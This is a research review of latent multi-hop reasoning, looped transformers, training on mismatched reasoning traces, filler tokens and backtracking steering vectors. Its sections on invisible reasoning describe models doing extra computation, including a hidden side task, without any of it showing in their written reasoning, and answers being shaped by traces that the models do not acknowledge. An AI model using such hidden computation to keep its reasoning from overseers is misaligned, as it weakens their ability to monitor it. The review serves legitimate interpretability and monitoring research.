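The two-hop training questions draw on only 95% of the facts, called practised facts. The model also learns the other 5%, called isolated facts, but never has to combine them during training. In the test, a familiar combination is a new question built from two practised facts, and an unseen combination is a question built from two isolated facts. The main experiment used about 273,600 two-hop training questions, or 7.2 per practised fact.

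When trained only on answers, the model generalised to familiar combinations long after it had fitted the training questions, a pattern of delayed generalisation known as grokking. It had still not generalised to unseen combinations after millions of training steps. When the training data included the written middle step, the model was nearly perfect on familiar combinations after about 4,000 training steps and later learned the unseen ones. Even a two-layer version reached 100% on familiar combinations and 99.4% on unseen ones after 20,000 training steps.

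The unseen combinations are probably less novel than the paper suggests. Yao and colleagues describe them as pairing relations that never occur together in training, but they split the data by fact, not by relation. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025) extended the same basic setup in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?* and stated that both groups of facts share the same entities and relations. There are 40,000 ordered pairs of relations, so 273,600 training questions would cover each pair almost seven times on average. The test is still meaningful because the model has to answer a familiar kind of question using facts it has never combined.

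Yao and colleagues also prove a bound on the gap between test and training loss. If the model has mastered the familiar combinations, then

gap² ≤ (2s²α / N) · (D₁ + D₂).

Here α is the share of unseen combinations in the test, N is the number of training examples, and s measures how widely the loss varies. D₁ is the mismatch between training and test in predicting the bridge from the question, and D₂ is the mismatch in predicting the answer once the bridge is there. Training on written bridges can make both mismatches small. But the formula gives only an upper limit, so it can't prove that answer-only training must fail, and it doesn't describe hidden states.

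### Errors in the written bridge

Yao and colleagues next replaced some bridges or answers in the two-hop training questions with random entities. The two-layer model then had these accuracies on familiar and unseen combinations:

| Training questions with an error | Wrong answer: familiar | Wrong answer: unseen | Wrong bridge: familiar | Wrong bridge: unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100.0% | 99.4% | 100.0% | 99.4% |
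| 5% | 99.0% | 97.8% | 53.3% | 51.3% |
| 20% | 95.1% | 77.6% | 10.6% | 7.5% |
| 40% | 86.6% | 49.1% | 1.8% | 0.3% |

The researchers describe training with written steps as robust to a tolerable amount of noise. This is fair when only the answers are wrong, but making the bridge wrong in 5% of training examples cut accuracy roughly in half. Accuracy was similar when the answer was wrong as well (55.4% and 53.7%). This makes sense because a wrong bridge already corrupts both steps. "Anna, dentist, brother → Jones, Tom" teaches the model that Anna's dentist is Jones and that Jones's brother is Tom. In one case the researchers traced, the model had learned a wrong bridge from a training question and repeated it in another question with the same first entity and relation.

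The results were very different for pretrained models. Yao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on worked mathematics solutions whose expressions they had corrupted by skipping steps or changing results. At the highest noise setting, accuracy on GSM8K was 68.8%, compared with 69.4% for clean solutions. A pretrained model can already do much of the arithmetic, so it may learn little from these solutions except to write out steps. Experiments with wholly unrelated traces test this more directly.

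### One fact per run

To locate each step inside the eight-layer model, Yao and colleagues combined the logit lens with causal tracing, a form of activation patching. The replacement states came from a question with one token changed, say "dentist" to "lawyer". If a replacement left the top token at the target position unchanged, they dropped that state from the circuit. Two stages remained:

1. At "brother", the lower layers look up the first fact. The bridge becomes readable at layer 3 for familiar combinations and layer 5 for unseen ones. The layers above carry it to the output, and the model writes "Weber".
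2. "Weber" is now part of the input, and the model runs again. It uses "brother" and "Weber", ignores "Anna" and "dentist", and writes "Tom".

In the answer-only model, the bridge becomes readable earlier in the question, in layer 5 at the word "dentist". Later layers then combine it with "brother". This circuit appears only for familiar combinations.

The two-layer model also developed the two stages when it trained with the bridge. Models trained on two-hop questions could not answer three-hop questions directly, but they could answer them if the researchers split each one into two overlapping two-hop questions. After the researchers added three-hop questions to the training data, accuracy passed 90% on both familiar and unseen combinations, and the circuit had three stages. The models seem to learn a fixed number of steps rather than a general procedure for following facts.

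Yao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought training internalises the reasoning steps. This is a much weaker sense of "internalise" than in gradual removal, where the steps disappear from the text. Their model still writes "Weber" at test time, and it can't begin the second stage until it has. Each stage looks up one fact in a separate run.

The model that writes the bridge does the second hop in a new run, with all eight layers available. In the first run, the layers above the third only pass the bridge on to the output. Finding the bridge at layer 3 instead of layer 5 therefore doesn't help the paper's case much, although the paper suggests that it leaves more layers for the second hop.

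The two readings also come from different tokens, "brother" in one model and "dentist" in the other. At "dentist", the second relation hasn't appeared yet, so a model's hidden state there is the same as in the one-fact question "Anna, dentist". Both models learned to answer that question with "Weber", so the bridge should be readable at "dentist" in both models by the last layer. A fair comparison would follow it through the layers at that token.

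Decoding the bridge entity from the hidden states, even with a fair method, would not show when the model starts to use it. Ye and colleagues studied models trained to give only the answer. They could decode the bridge from layer 5 in 92.1% of practised cases while the model was still memorising and could not yet combine facts.

Yao and colleagues also tested whether models trained with the written bridge could reason without writing it. They doubled the number of layers by using the same weights twice, and put a mask token where the bridge would normally be. They report that the models still predicted the right answer at that position. If so, the weights can pass the bridge along without the model writing it.

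This only partly answers the objection. Doubling the depth restores the second run that writing a token would have provided, so the result suggests that the extra run matters more than the word. It doesn't show that the original eight layers can do both hops in one run. The paper gives no accuracy figure for the experiment and no comparison with an answer-only model whose layers also run twice.

### Why silent models fail at the second hop

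A two-hop question can also mix a practised fact with an isolated one. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, tested all four combinations on models that never write the bridge. The last column is for a looped model, which runs the same layers twice:

| First fact | Second fact | Ordinary model | Looped model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practised | Practised | 100% | 100% |
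| Isolated | Practised | over 80% | 97% |
| Practised | Isolated | near 0% | 97% |
| Isolated | Isolated | near 0% | 84% |

The ordinary model can therefore use an isolated fact as the first hop but not as the second. Ye and colleagues attribute its success on the first hop to a change in the geometry of its hidden states. Several facts can lead to the same bridge. For example, Dr Weber might be both Anna's dentist and Paul's neighbour. Early in training, the layer-5 states for Dr Weber point in different directions depending on which fact led there. The states from practised facts later converge, and the model begins to answer familiar combinations. The states from isolated facts join the cluster later still, as accuracy rises on questions that begin with an isolated fact.

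Ye and colleagues also inserted the state for one bridge entity into a question about another. After the models had generalised, this often produced the answer that the inserted bridge implied, so the state works as a reusable representation of the entity. But clustering alone isn't enough to answer correctly, because the model must also have learned the second hop. In larger models and on three-hop questions, the states clustered well before accuracy rose.

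Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure in second place to where the model stores its facts. When it answers "Weber, brother", the lower layers look up Tom and the upper layers only convert the result into an output. As evidence, a single linear map predicted the final state from the layer-5 state almost perfectly for one-fact questions, but much less well for two-hop questions. Cutting the attention from the second relation to the first in layers 6 to 8 reduced two-hop accuracy to nearly zero, while a similar cut in one-fact questions had little effect.

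When a model answers a two-hop question silently, it identifies the bridge, "Weber", only at about layer 5. The lower layers, which store the fact about Dr Weber's brother, have already run by then, so the upper layers can complete the second hop only if two-hop training has stored that fact there too. If the model writes the bridge, "Weber" re-enters the bottom of the network as input, and the model can look up the fact as usual. This explains the result of Yao and colleagues without assuming silent two-hop reasoning.

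On this account, a model that answers without writing the middle step has to store each fact twice. Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025), in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, tested this by estimating how much information their models held. For example, if 1,000 people have 17 relations each, there are 17,000 facts, and each takes about 10 bits because it names one person out of 1,000. Storing every fact once takes about 170,000 bits, and storing it twice takes about 340,000. Memorising the answer to every two-hop question separately takes 17 × 17 × 1,000 × 10, or about 2.9 million bits.

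The models had 250,000 to 15 million parameters, and the predictions were based on an assumed capacity of about 2 bits per parameter, a figure from earlier work. Models that answered without writing the bridge fitted the prediction for two copies best, while models that wrote it were closer to the prediction for one. The estimate is rough, since the trained models held only about 1.6 bits per parameter on one-fact questions.

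Written steps did not guarantee generalisation in this experiment. The models could always use a fact as the second hop, even if no training question had used it there. But they never generalised to questions starting from a person who had not started any training question, and results for other omissions varied between runs. Yao and colleagues' split avoids the hardest of these cases, because almost every entity has many practised facts and so starts some training question.

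Johnston and colleagues also used linear probes to decode the bridge. The probes did no better on silent models that generalised than on models that had memorised their answers, although the two kinds of model differed clearly in behaviour and estimated storage.

### Running the same layers again

Looped transformers give a model a second lookup without a written token. They send the hidden states through the same stack of layers several times:

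new states = f(old states), with the same f in every round.

Facts stored in f are available in each round, so one copy can serve both hops. Zhang and colleagues ran four layers twice, which raised accuracy on isolated second facts from near zero to the levels in the table. An appendix gives a lower figure, 60%, when both facts are isolated, so that result is less settled. The looped model's bridge states were also closer to the form in which entities enter the network. The cosine similarity between the bridge at layer 5 and the same entity at layer 1 was 0.81, versus about zero in the ordinary model.

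*Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) found a similar result with the same numbers of entities and relations. A four-layer model failed on unseen combinations when it ran through its layers once, but began to solve them when it was trained with two passes. An ordinary eight-layer model with the same amount of computation failed, although the logit lens could find the bridge in its hidden states.

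On a smaller set of facts, a model trained with eight rounds learned chains of up to 16 hops. It handled up to 24 hops when given more rounds at test time, but too many rounds made its predictions worse. *DiscoLoop* (2026) notes that plain looped transformters can also train slowly and generalise imperfectly, and proposes a loop that feeds back token embeddings together with hidden states.

But an ordinary transformer can learn to combine isolated facts without writing the middle step if its training data are arranged differently. In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, Venuto and Venuto (2026) trained an eight-layer GPT-2-style model on each single fact a second time, adding a placeholder token that moved the fact to the position of a second hop. On a graph with 200 entities and 20 relations, the model went from near-zero accuracy on unseen combinations to complete generalisation.

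This worked only when both practised and isolated facts appeared in the new format and the model still trained on two-hop questions about the practised ones. Generalisation was partial when only some isolated facts appeared in the new format. The earlier failures therefore came from the training data as well as the architecture. Neither a written middle step nor a loop is necessary.

### Silent composition in large models

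Large pretrained models have similar trouble with newly learned facts. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts. The models could combine two of these facts only when they wrote out their reasoning. They could sometimes combine an invented fact with one learned in pretraining without writing out the reasoning. Perhaps pretraining presents a fact in enough different contexts to make it usable as a second hop, though this experiment doesn't test this.

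Models have since become much better at combining facts from pretraining without writing the middle step. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, asked questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. To answer, the model has to recall that Tesla died at 86 and that element 86 is radon, without writing anything in between. GPT-4 answered 9.7% of two-hop questions correctly, and Gemini 3 Pro answered 60%. On three-hop questions the scores were 3.9% and 34%, and no model did much better than chance on four-hop questions.

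The Gemini figures come from tests that put filler, the numbers from 1 to 300, between the question and the answer. Without the filler, the model scored 46% on two-hop questions and 18% on three-hop questions. The filler gives the model more positions at which to compute, though it contains nothing about the question.

Greenblatt could not switch off Gemini's reasoning and marked as wrong any response that returned reasoning. There is still a small chance that some reasoning went unseen. The improvement since GPT-4 also can't be credited specifically to chain-of-thought training, because the newer models differ in size, data and many other aspects of training.

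## Training on reasoning traces that are wrong or unrelated

Written reasoning may help partly by giving the model more positions at which to compute, as filler numbers did for Gemini 3 Pro on two-hop questions. To separate this effect from the effect of the steps' meaning, researchers have trained models on traces that don't fit the problem.

### Search logs from the wrong maze

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained transformers from scratch to find a path through a maze on a 30 × 30 grid. Each model had about 380 million parameters and trained on 500,000 examples, each with a maze, a trace and a correct path. The traces were logs of A*, a search algorithm that repeatedly explores the open cell with the lowest value of

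f = g + h,

where g is the number of steps from the start and h is the horizontal plus vertical distance to the goal. A cell that is 2 steps from the start, and 3 columns and 1 row from the goal, has f = 2 + 4 = 6. The log lists every cell that the algorithm opens or closes, so a program can check a model's trace line by line.

For a second set of models, the researchers shuffled the traces among the problems. Each problem kept its own path, but its trace now described a search through a different maze with a different start and goal. They tested all models on 1,000 new mazes of each kind. Wilson mazes have corridors and no loops, depth-first mazes have longer corridors, caves have open chambers and loops, and random-wall mazes have walls scattered over 30% to 50% of the grid.

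| Training mazes | Training traces | Wilson | Depth-first | Caves | Random walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | none | 10.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Wilson | correct | 79.9% | 54.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Wilson | swapped | 83.3% | 52.6% | 11.7% | 0.2% |
| Random walls | correct | 40.8% | 19.9% | 62.1% | 56.2% |
| Random walls | swapped | 45.8% | 29.0% | 95.4% | 89.1% |

On Wilson mazes, training on swapped traces raised accuracy from 10% to 83%, slightly more than training on correct traces did. For models trained on mazes with random walls, swapped traces also did better than correct ones on every kind of maze, and a second random seed gave the same ranking.

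The swapped models never wrote a valid trace, so all their correct answers followed invalid ones. Models trained on correct traces also sometimes gave correct answers after invalid traces. On the kind of maze used in training, this was true of 2.3% of the Wilson model's correct answers and 18.9% of the random-wall model's. In a separate experiment with 50,000 training mazes, the share rose from 12% on searches of familiar length to 48% on the longest ones, while accuracy fell from 68% to 16%. However, the checker marks a whole trace invalid if one line is wrong, even if the rest was useful.

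Reinforcement learning on checked answers didn't reliably fix the traces. It raised the random-wall model's accuracy on random-wall mazes from 56% to 89%, but the share of correct answers with a valid trace fell from 81% to 43%.

The comparison may make the swapped traces look better than they are. Across all test mazes, the random-wall model trained on correct logs broke the format in 31% of its traces, compared with 4% for the one trained on swapped logs. Many runs also reached the 32,000-token limit without a solution. It may be harder to finish imitating a real search than to write a plausible log that doesn't match any particular maze.

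The result is also much weaker in a pretrained model. When Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 50,000 Wilson mazes, training on swapped traces gave lower accuracy than training on answers alone on four of the five kinds of maze, though sometimes only slightly. On depth-first mazes, accuracy was 78% with answers only, 77% with swapped traces and 99% with correct ones. These results suggest that swapped traces added nothing and that correct ones sometimes helped a lot, although the paper describes them as largely consistent with the main experiment.

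This study measures only outputs, so it provides only indirect evidence about hidden states. Because the answer tokens can attend to the trace tokens, training on the answer also shapes the hidden states at the trace positions. The model could therefore use those states to solve the real maze while the text describes another one. But the swapped logs also contain much general information about grids, such as which cells are neighbours, and the model may have learned that from them instead. Probing the trace positions for the correct path would help decide between these explanations.

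### School mathematics gives a different result

*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) repeated the swap with synthetic word problems whose quantities depend on one another. A program can check whether each step of a trace uses the right quantities. The researchers trained models with 124 million parameters on problems with up to 15 operations. They also trained a model on answers only, and others on traces in which they had randomly shuffled the tokens of the opening sentences.

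| Operations | Correct traces | First 30% of sentences scrambled | No trace | Swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 8 | 100% | 99.6% | 84.6% | 66.4% |
| 15 | 98.8% | 74.9% | 24.7% | 19.9% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 43.5% | 18.0% | 16.5% |

All arithmetic is modulo 23, and multiplying by zero gives zero, so always answering 0 would score about 15%. The swapped model scored close to that at 20 operations.

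Puduppully and colleagues emphasise that the model trained on swapped traces still answered 82% of problems correctly within the training range. But the model trained without traces answered 88% correctly, so the swapped traces did not help. Most problems in that range are short enough to solve without writing out any steps.

Scrambling did much less damage. With 10% of the sentences scrambled, the model matched the one trained on clean traces, though none of its own traces passed the checker. The match is not very surprising, because the scrambled block still contains the right names and values and the rest of the derivation is intact.

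A similar caution applies to the model trained on correct traces. On problems with 23 operations, 750 of its 2,376 correct answers (31.6%) followed an invalid trace. In 234 of these, a step used the wrong quantity but got the right value, and in 119 the trace later multiplied a wrong value by zero. The model may well have used such traces to reach its answers. Another 352 traces didn't parse.

Puduppully and colleagues suggest that swapped traces generalised better in mazes than in word problems because unfamiliar mazes have a new layout on a grid of the same size, while harder word problems need a longer chain of calculations. This difference doesn't explain why swapped traces didn't help even on word problems of familiar length.

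Their study also measures only outputs. The benchmark's creators had already probed models trained on correct traces and taken the results as evidence of planning. Fitting the same probes to the swapped model would test more directly what its hidden states contain.

### Dots instead of steps

In an earlier experiment, the intermediate tokens had no meaning. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) trained a four-layer transformer with 34 million parameters to decide whether any three items in a list add up to zero in each digit position, modulo 10. For example, 10, 73 and 27 do, because 1 + 7 + 2 = 10 and 0 + 3 + 7 = 10. On lists of 12 items, a model that produced a row of dots before answering reached 100% accuracy, while one that answered immediately reached 66%, close to chance.

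The dots worked only when half of the training examples included the written sum of every pair of items and the other half had dots in place of these sums. No pair depends on another, so the model can compute all the sums simultaneously at different dots, and a later layer can check for a third item that completes each pair. Training on dots alone gave about 71% on lists of 14, no better than answering immediately. Mixing the dots with written steps that built on earlier results also failed in eight of nine runs.

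Pfau and colleagues also examined the hidden states by freezing all the earlier layers and retraining only the final attention layer to answer from fewer dots. Accuracy rose as more dots were kept, reaching 98% with 60% of them. In a control task easy enough to solve without dots, 2% of the dots were enough for perfect accuracy. In the hard task, the hidden states at the dots therefore reflected computation relevant to the answer.

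Unlike written steps, filler tokens can't carry an intermediate result back to the network's first layer, because a dot is the same token whatever the model has computed. They add room for parallel work but don't allow a longer sequence of operations. Swapped traces may have the same limit, which would fit their failure on long word problems. It is not yet known whether the maze models did parallel work at their trace tokens.

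### Invisible reasoning in large models

Commercial models such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 gained nothing from filler in 2023 tests that Pfau and colleagues cite, but many later models do benefit. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested 13 large models in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*. They used the term "invisible reasoning" for computation that affects the answer but leaves no interpretable trace in the output. Claude Opus 4.5 improved from 71.8% to 81.8% on four-digit multiplication and from 45.8% to 57.0% on nested arithmetic when the numbers 1 to 100 were inserted as filler between the question and the answer. Filler placed before the question made little difference.

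The largest gain, 30 points for Claude Opus 4.6 on arithmetic, is unreliable. That model often wrote out its reasoning despite instructions not to, and the researchers discarded those responses, so the remaining problems may have been easier. Several models did not improve, and in one test of Qwen3.5-397B, a list of animals cut multiplication accuracy from 91% to zero because the model stopped following the answer format.

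The researchers examined Qwen3-235B's hidden states on a task that asks how many variables a piece of code assigns. Animal names helped much more as filler than Fibonacci numbers did. At layer 75, a probe on the averaged states of the filler tokens predicted the answer with 70% accuracy for animals and 55% for Fibonacci numbers, where chance was 20%. The baseline probe, without filler, reached 56%. Patching the animal states into a Fibonacci run at any of the tested layers up to layer 30 recovered over 90% of the difference in task accuracy.

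Hidden work on the question can't explain all of the benefit from filler tokens. On a multiplication test without worked examples, counting tokens used as filler raised Qwen's accuracy from 57.3% to 60.9%. Accuracy was still 60.7% when the researchers blocked the filler from attending to anything before it, which left the filler positions with no access to the question. Some of the benefit must therefore come from another effect, perhaps a shift in positions or attention.

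Baherwani and colleagues also told Claude Opus 4.5 to write "N/A" whenever the product was odd. Filler raised its success on those problems from 33.5% to 44.5% without lowering its accuracy on the others. The hidden task was easy, since the last digits of the two factors determine whether the product is odd, and filler produced no clear gain on two harder conditions.

Neither reinforcement learning nor imitation strengthened the effect or produced a benefit from filler that lasted at test time. Reinforcement learning did make Qwen3-235B use some fillers much more than others. On multiplication, it converged on colours, fruits and the NATO alphabet after about 30 steps.

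### Swapping traces after training

If a model uses its trace only as room for hidden computation, another trace of the same length should do just as well. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, tested this as a check within a study of how reinforcement learning makes reasoning harder to read. For a question x, a model wrote a trace z and an answer y. They then replaced z with five traces z′ that the same model had written for other questions, all from the same tenth of the length distribution, and calculated

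gap = P(y | x, z) − average of P(y | x, z′).

Suppose a model gives its answer a probability of 0.90 after its own trace, and 0.02, 0.10, 0.05, 0.20 and 0.03 after the five others. The average of those five is 0.08, so the gap is 0.82. If the average were 0.88, the gap would be only 0.02, and the content of the trace would hardly affect the answer's probability.

Sullivan and Koller tested Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, trained on GSM8K by imitation or by reinforcement learning on checked answers. The average gap was positive for every model. It was mostly between 0.84 and 0.92 for Qwen, but only 0.05 for one Gemma checkpoint trained by imitation.

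They conclude that the models were not reasoning invisibly, but the test is not enough to establish that. A trace for a school problem usually ends by stating its result, so a model that only copied the last number would also show a large gap. A model could also work out the answer silently but still output a different number if the trace points to it. The test does show that these models' answers depend on what their traces contain.

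### When the text goes wrong

The experiments change the text at different times, so the models learn different things about it, which may explain why the results seem to conflict. When a model is trained throughout on mismatched traces, their content never helps to predict the answer, so training does not encourage the model to rely on it, though the model may still use the extra positions. Swapping one unrelated trace for another at test time should therefore have little effect on such a model, but neither the maze study nor the word-problem study tested this.

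Adding random errors to good traces leaves most of the text informative, so the model learns to rely on it and picks up the errors too. This is how wrong bridges in 5% of two-hop training questions could halve accuracy. As Valmeekam and colleagues swapped more of the maze traces, accuracy first fell and then recovered. With every trace swapped, it matched or exceeded the accuracy with correct traces. A trace that is always irrelevant may be easier to ignore than one that is sometimes right.

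Replacing the text of a trace only at test time measures a reliance on traces that the model already learned in training. Sullivan and Koller's models had learned from traces that led to their answers, so an unrelated trace misled them. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) reports a similar dependence in three large reasoning models, whose answers changed reliably when researchers inserted hints into their traces.

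The effect also depends on how much of the trace is replaced. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) replaced a single step with text of the same length from another problem. Average accuracy fell by only 0.2 points or about 2 points, depending on which step was replaced, probably because the model could still use the rest of the trace. On PrOntoQA, a logic test whose steps depend closely on one another, replacing even the kind of step that mattered least elsewhere lowered accuracy by 8.8 points.

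## A backtracking direction that exists before reasoning training

A pretrained model already has representations when reasoning training begins, unlike the small transformers trained from scratch on mazes or made-up facts. Training may repurpose an existing representation instead of creating a new one. Ward and colleagues found evidence of this in Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the reasoning model that DeepSeek made by training Llama-3.1-8B to imitate DeepSeek-R1. They studied backtracking, in which a model switches to another line of reasoning, often starting with "Wait".

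### The same vector in two models

The reasoning model generated traces for 300 prompts in ten categories, and GPT-4o labelled the sentences in which it backtracked. The researchers then ran both models on these traces and computed a steering vector from each model's hidden states as a difference of means, using the tokens 8 to 13 positions before a backtracking sentence. If "Wait" is the 100th token, these are tokens 87 to 92, which usually fall near the start of the previous sentence. Neither model has processed "Wait" at that point, so the states can't simply record the word. Vectors from these positions also caused more backtracking than vectors computed at the backtracking sentence itself.

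The researchers added each vector to the layer-10 states of each model during generation. They measured backtracking as the share of output words that were "wait" or "hmm".

| Vector computed from | Added to base model | Added to reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | no backtracking | backtracking |
| Reasoning model | no backtracking | backtracking |

The two vectors worked about equally well in the reasoning model and had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. Identical directions have a similarity of 1, and two random directions in a space this large would have a similarity close to 0.

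A vector computed from the base model's states makes the reasoning model backtrack, which suggests that reasoning training did not create the direction. Adding the same vector to the base model does not make it backtrack, so the base model seems to lack part of the mechanism. Ward and colleagues therefore propose that the base model already represents something that tends to precede backtracking, and that training changed later layers so that it triggers backtracking.

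The evidence that the direction existed before reasoning training is stronger than the evidence that the base model doesn't use it. The base model might revise its work without writing "wait" or "hmm", and counting those words would miss such revisions. It also seldom writes long deliberations, so it may have had few chances to backtrack.

### Controls and limits

Because any disturbance might make a reasoning model backtrack, the researchers also tried noise, the average hidden state, and vectors from two other reasoning steps, deduction and problem setup. To test whether larger activations alone would have the same effect, they added a scaled copy of each state to itself. The backtracking vector raised the share of "wait" far more than any of these controls.

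With noise, the outputs stayed coherent, and the researchers had the impression that the model backtracked slightly more often. Perhaps reasoning training makes a model somewhat more likely to reconsider whenever its internal states are unusual. This could also explain some of the backtracking vector's effect, although most of it must depend on the vector's direction.

Another simple explanation is that the vector directly raises the output score of "wait". To test this, Ward and colleagues used the logit lens to calculate the vector's average effect on the scores of all tokens containing "wait" or "but". The base model's layer-10 vector had no significant positive effect. Vectors from later layers did promote these tokens but were less effective for steering. The layer-10 vector therefore seems to act through later layers. This test doesn't show what the vector represents, and the researchers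 report that tests for a concept such as uncertainty were inconclusive.

The direction is also a poor detector of backtracking. Hidden states point partly along it in many contexts, and the model sometimes backtracks when the direction is absent or continues when it is present. Steering with the direction induced backtracking at moderate strengths but not at small ones. Ward and colleagues suggest that it is one of several signals that jointly trigger backtracking. They tested only one pair of models and describe the result as an existence proof.

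The word count is also a weak measure of backtracking, especially under strong steering. Without steering, GPT-4o classified 63% of the sentences containing the keyword as backtracking. At the highest strength for which the researchers report this comparison, it classified only 48% that way. The researchers' own reading put the figure at about 83%, and they found that GPT-4o sometimes labelled real backtracking as something else, such as estimating uncertainty. Even so, part of the measured increase may be extra "waits" without a change of approach.

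In *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025) examined the same two models at layer 15. They trained a crosscoder, a network that learns a shared set of directions, called features, for the hidden states of two models. It can separate features that both models use from those that belong mainly to one. From 32,768 features, they picked the 50 that most raised the probability of "wait" and the 50 that most lowered it.

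Both groups contained many shared features, as the reuse hypothesis predicts. But they also contained features specific to the reasoning model, especially the group that lowered the probability. Training may therefore have added some representations as well as reusing old ones. The researchers warn that crosscoders don't sort features perfectly, so the proportions are uncertain.

### Confidence as a possible meaning

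Two 2026 studies suggest what the direction might represent. Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues studied three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026). Each time a model proposed an answer in its trace, they appended a sentence that made it rate its confidence from 0 to 9. They then subtracted the average hidden state for low ratings from the average for high ratings.

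This confidence direction also controlled backtracking. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, subtracting it raised the probability that the next token was a word such as "Wait" or "But" by 40 percentage points, and adding it lowered the probability by 34 points. A second direction, computed from whether the model went on to commit to its answer, controlled backtracking about as well but had little effect on the confidence ratings. The two directions were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of 0.03 in the layers around the one where steering worked best. These results fit the suggestion that several signals can trigger backtracking.

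*The Value Axis* (Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey, 2026) derives the direction from a different kind of task, using written conversations in which a model has to guess a hidden rule, such as "include a dash", from feedback of +1 or −1. The researchers compared Qwen3-8B's hidden states before and after the point in a paragraph where the rule was satisfied. On competition mathematics problems, the states moved towards the negative end of the resulting axis just before the model backtracked. Pushing the states towards the negative end caused more backtracking, and pushing them towards the positive end caused less.

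A base model could plausibly represent how well a piece of reasoning is going, since this helps predict what a writer will say next. But Cheng and colleagues tested only reasoning models and left the effect of training to future work. The value axis also came from a model that had already learned to reason. These studies make confidence a good candidate for what the direction represents, but they don't show that the base model's vector represents it.

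### Steering a base model to reason

Two of the researchers behind the Llama experiment also worked on *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025), which makes the much broader claim that base models already have most of the skills reasoning models use, and that reasoning training mainly teaches when to use them. The team tested this with a hybrid in which a base model writes the text and a reasoning model decides which kind of step comes next.

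They first sorted the reasoning model's steps into categories. They averaged its hidden states over each of 430,122 sentences and trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each average as a combination of a few learned directions. They limited the autoencoder to 5 to 50 directions so that each would act as a category, and found that 10 to 20 were usually enough. A language model then named the categories.

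For each category, the researchers trained a steering vector that made the base model more likely to write the sentences the reasoning model had written. They also trained a general vector on randomly chosen reasoning text. During generation, the reasoning model processed the text so far, and the autoencoder identified the category of the current step. Without changing the base model's weights, the researchers added that category's vector to its hidden states at several strengths and kept the next token to which the reasoning model assigned the highest probability.

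They measured success as the share of the performance gap that the hybrid closed:

gap recovery = (hybrid − base) / (reasoning model − base).

These are the results of the 2025 version on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems:

| Base model | Reasoning model | Base | Hybrid | Reasoning | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 66.2% | 68.4% | 78.6% | 18% |
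| Llama-3.1-8B | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 27.8% | 29.6% | 79.8% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 58.6% | 75.4% | 86.4% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 59.4% | 74.6% | 86.0% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ-32B | 63.4% | 84.4% | 86.4% | 91% |

The hybrid reached the paper's headline figure of 91% while steering only 12% of tokens. The percentages mean less on GSM8K, where the larger base models already did well. For Qwen2.5-32B and its distilled version, recovering 82% of the gap meant gaining 1.8 points out of a possible 2.2.

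To find out which parts of the hybrid mattered, Venhoff and colleagues removed them one at a time from the pair with QwQ-32B:

| Steering | MATH500 |
|---|---|
| None | 63.4% |
| General vector only | 76.8% |
| General vector and random directions | 77.2% |
| General vector and category vectors chosen at random | 77.8% |
| General vector and category vectors chosen by the reasoning model | 84.4% |

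These results only partly support the "when" in the paper's title. The general vector alone accounted for 13.4 of the 21 points gained, and it carries no information about which step should come next. It seems to change the style of the answer, for example by making explanations more complete. Choosing the right category at the right moment added 6.6 points over choosing at random, which is less than a third of the 23-point gap between the base model and QwQ-32B.

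The reasoning model chose the moment and also helped select the tokens. If the run with random directions kept this selection step, its low score suggests that selection alone adds little, but random directions may have produced few good candidates.

A 2026 revision narrows the claim considerably. It covers nine reasoning models, including four from the Open-Reasoner-Zero series, which were made by applying reinforcement learning directly to base models. Average recovery was about 76% for models trained with reinforcement learning, but only 11% for distilled ones. For the Llama pair that Ward and colleagues studied, the three results were −3.4%, 1.2% and −5.5%. A negative figure means that the hybrid did worse than the unsteered base model. The 56% recovery that the 2025 version reported for this pair on GSM8K therefore didn't hold up.

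The Llama pair is thus the best evidence that distilled models reuse an existing backtracking direction, but it is among the weakest evidence that a base model only needs a signal for when to reason. These findings are compatible because a distilled model may respond to a direction the base model already had while also having learned much that steering can't supply. The failure of steering also fits the earlier finding that neither backtracking vector made the base model backtrack.

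### How much a fixed vector can do

*Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) reports that training one vector per layer, with all other weights frozen, matched full reinforcement learning on standard mathematics tests. The paper's interpretation is that reinforcement learning amplifies skills the model already has.

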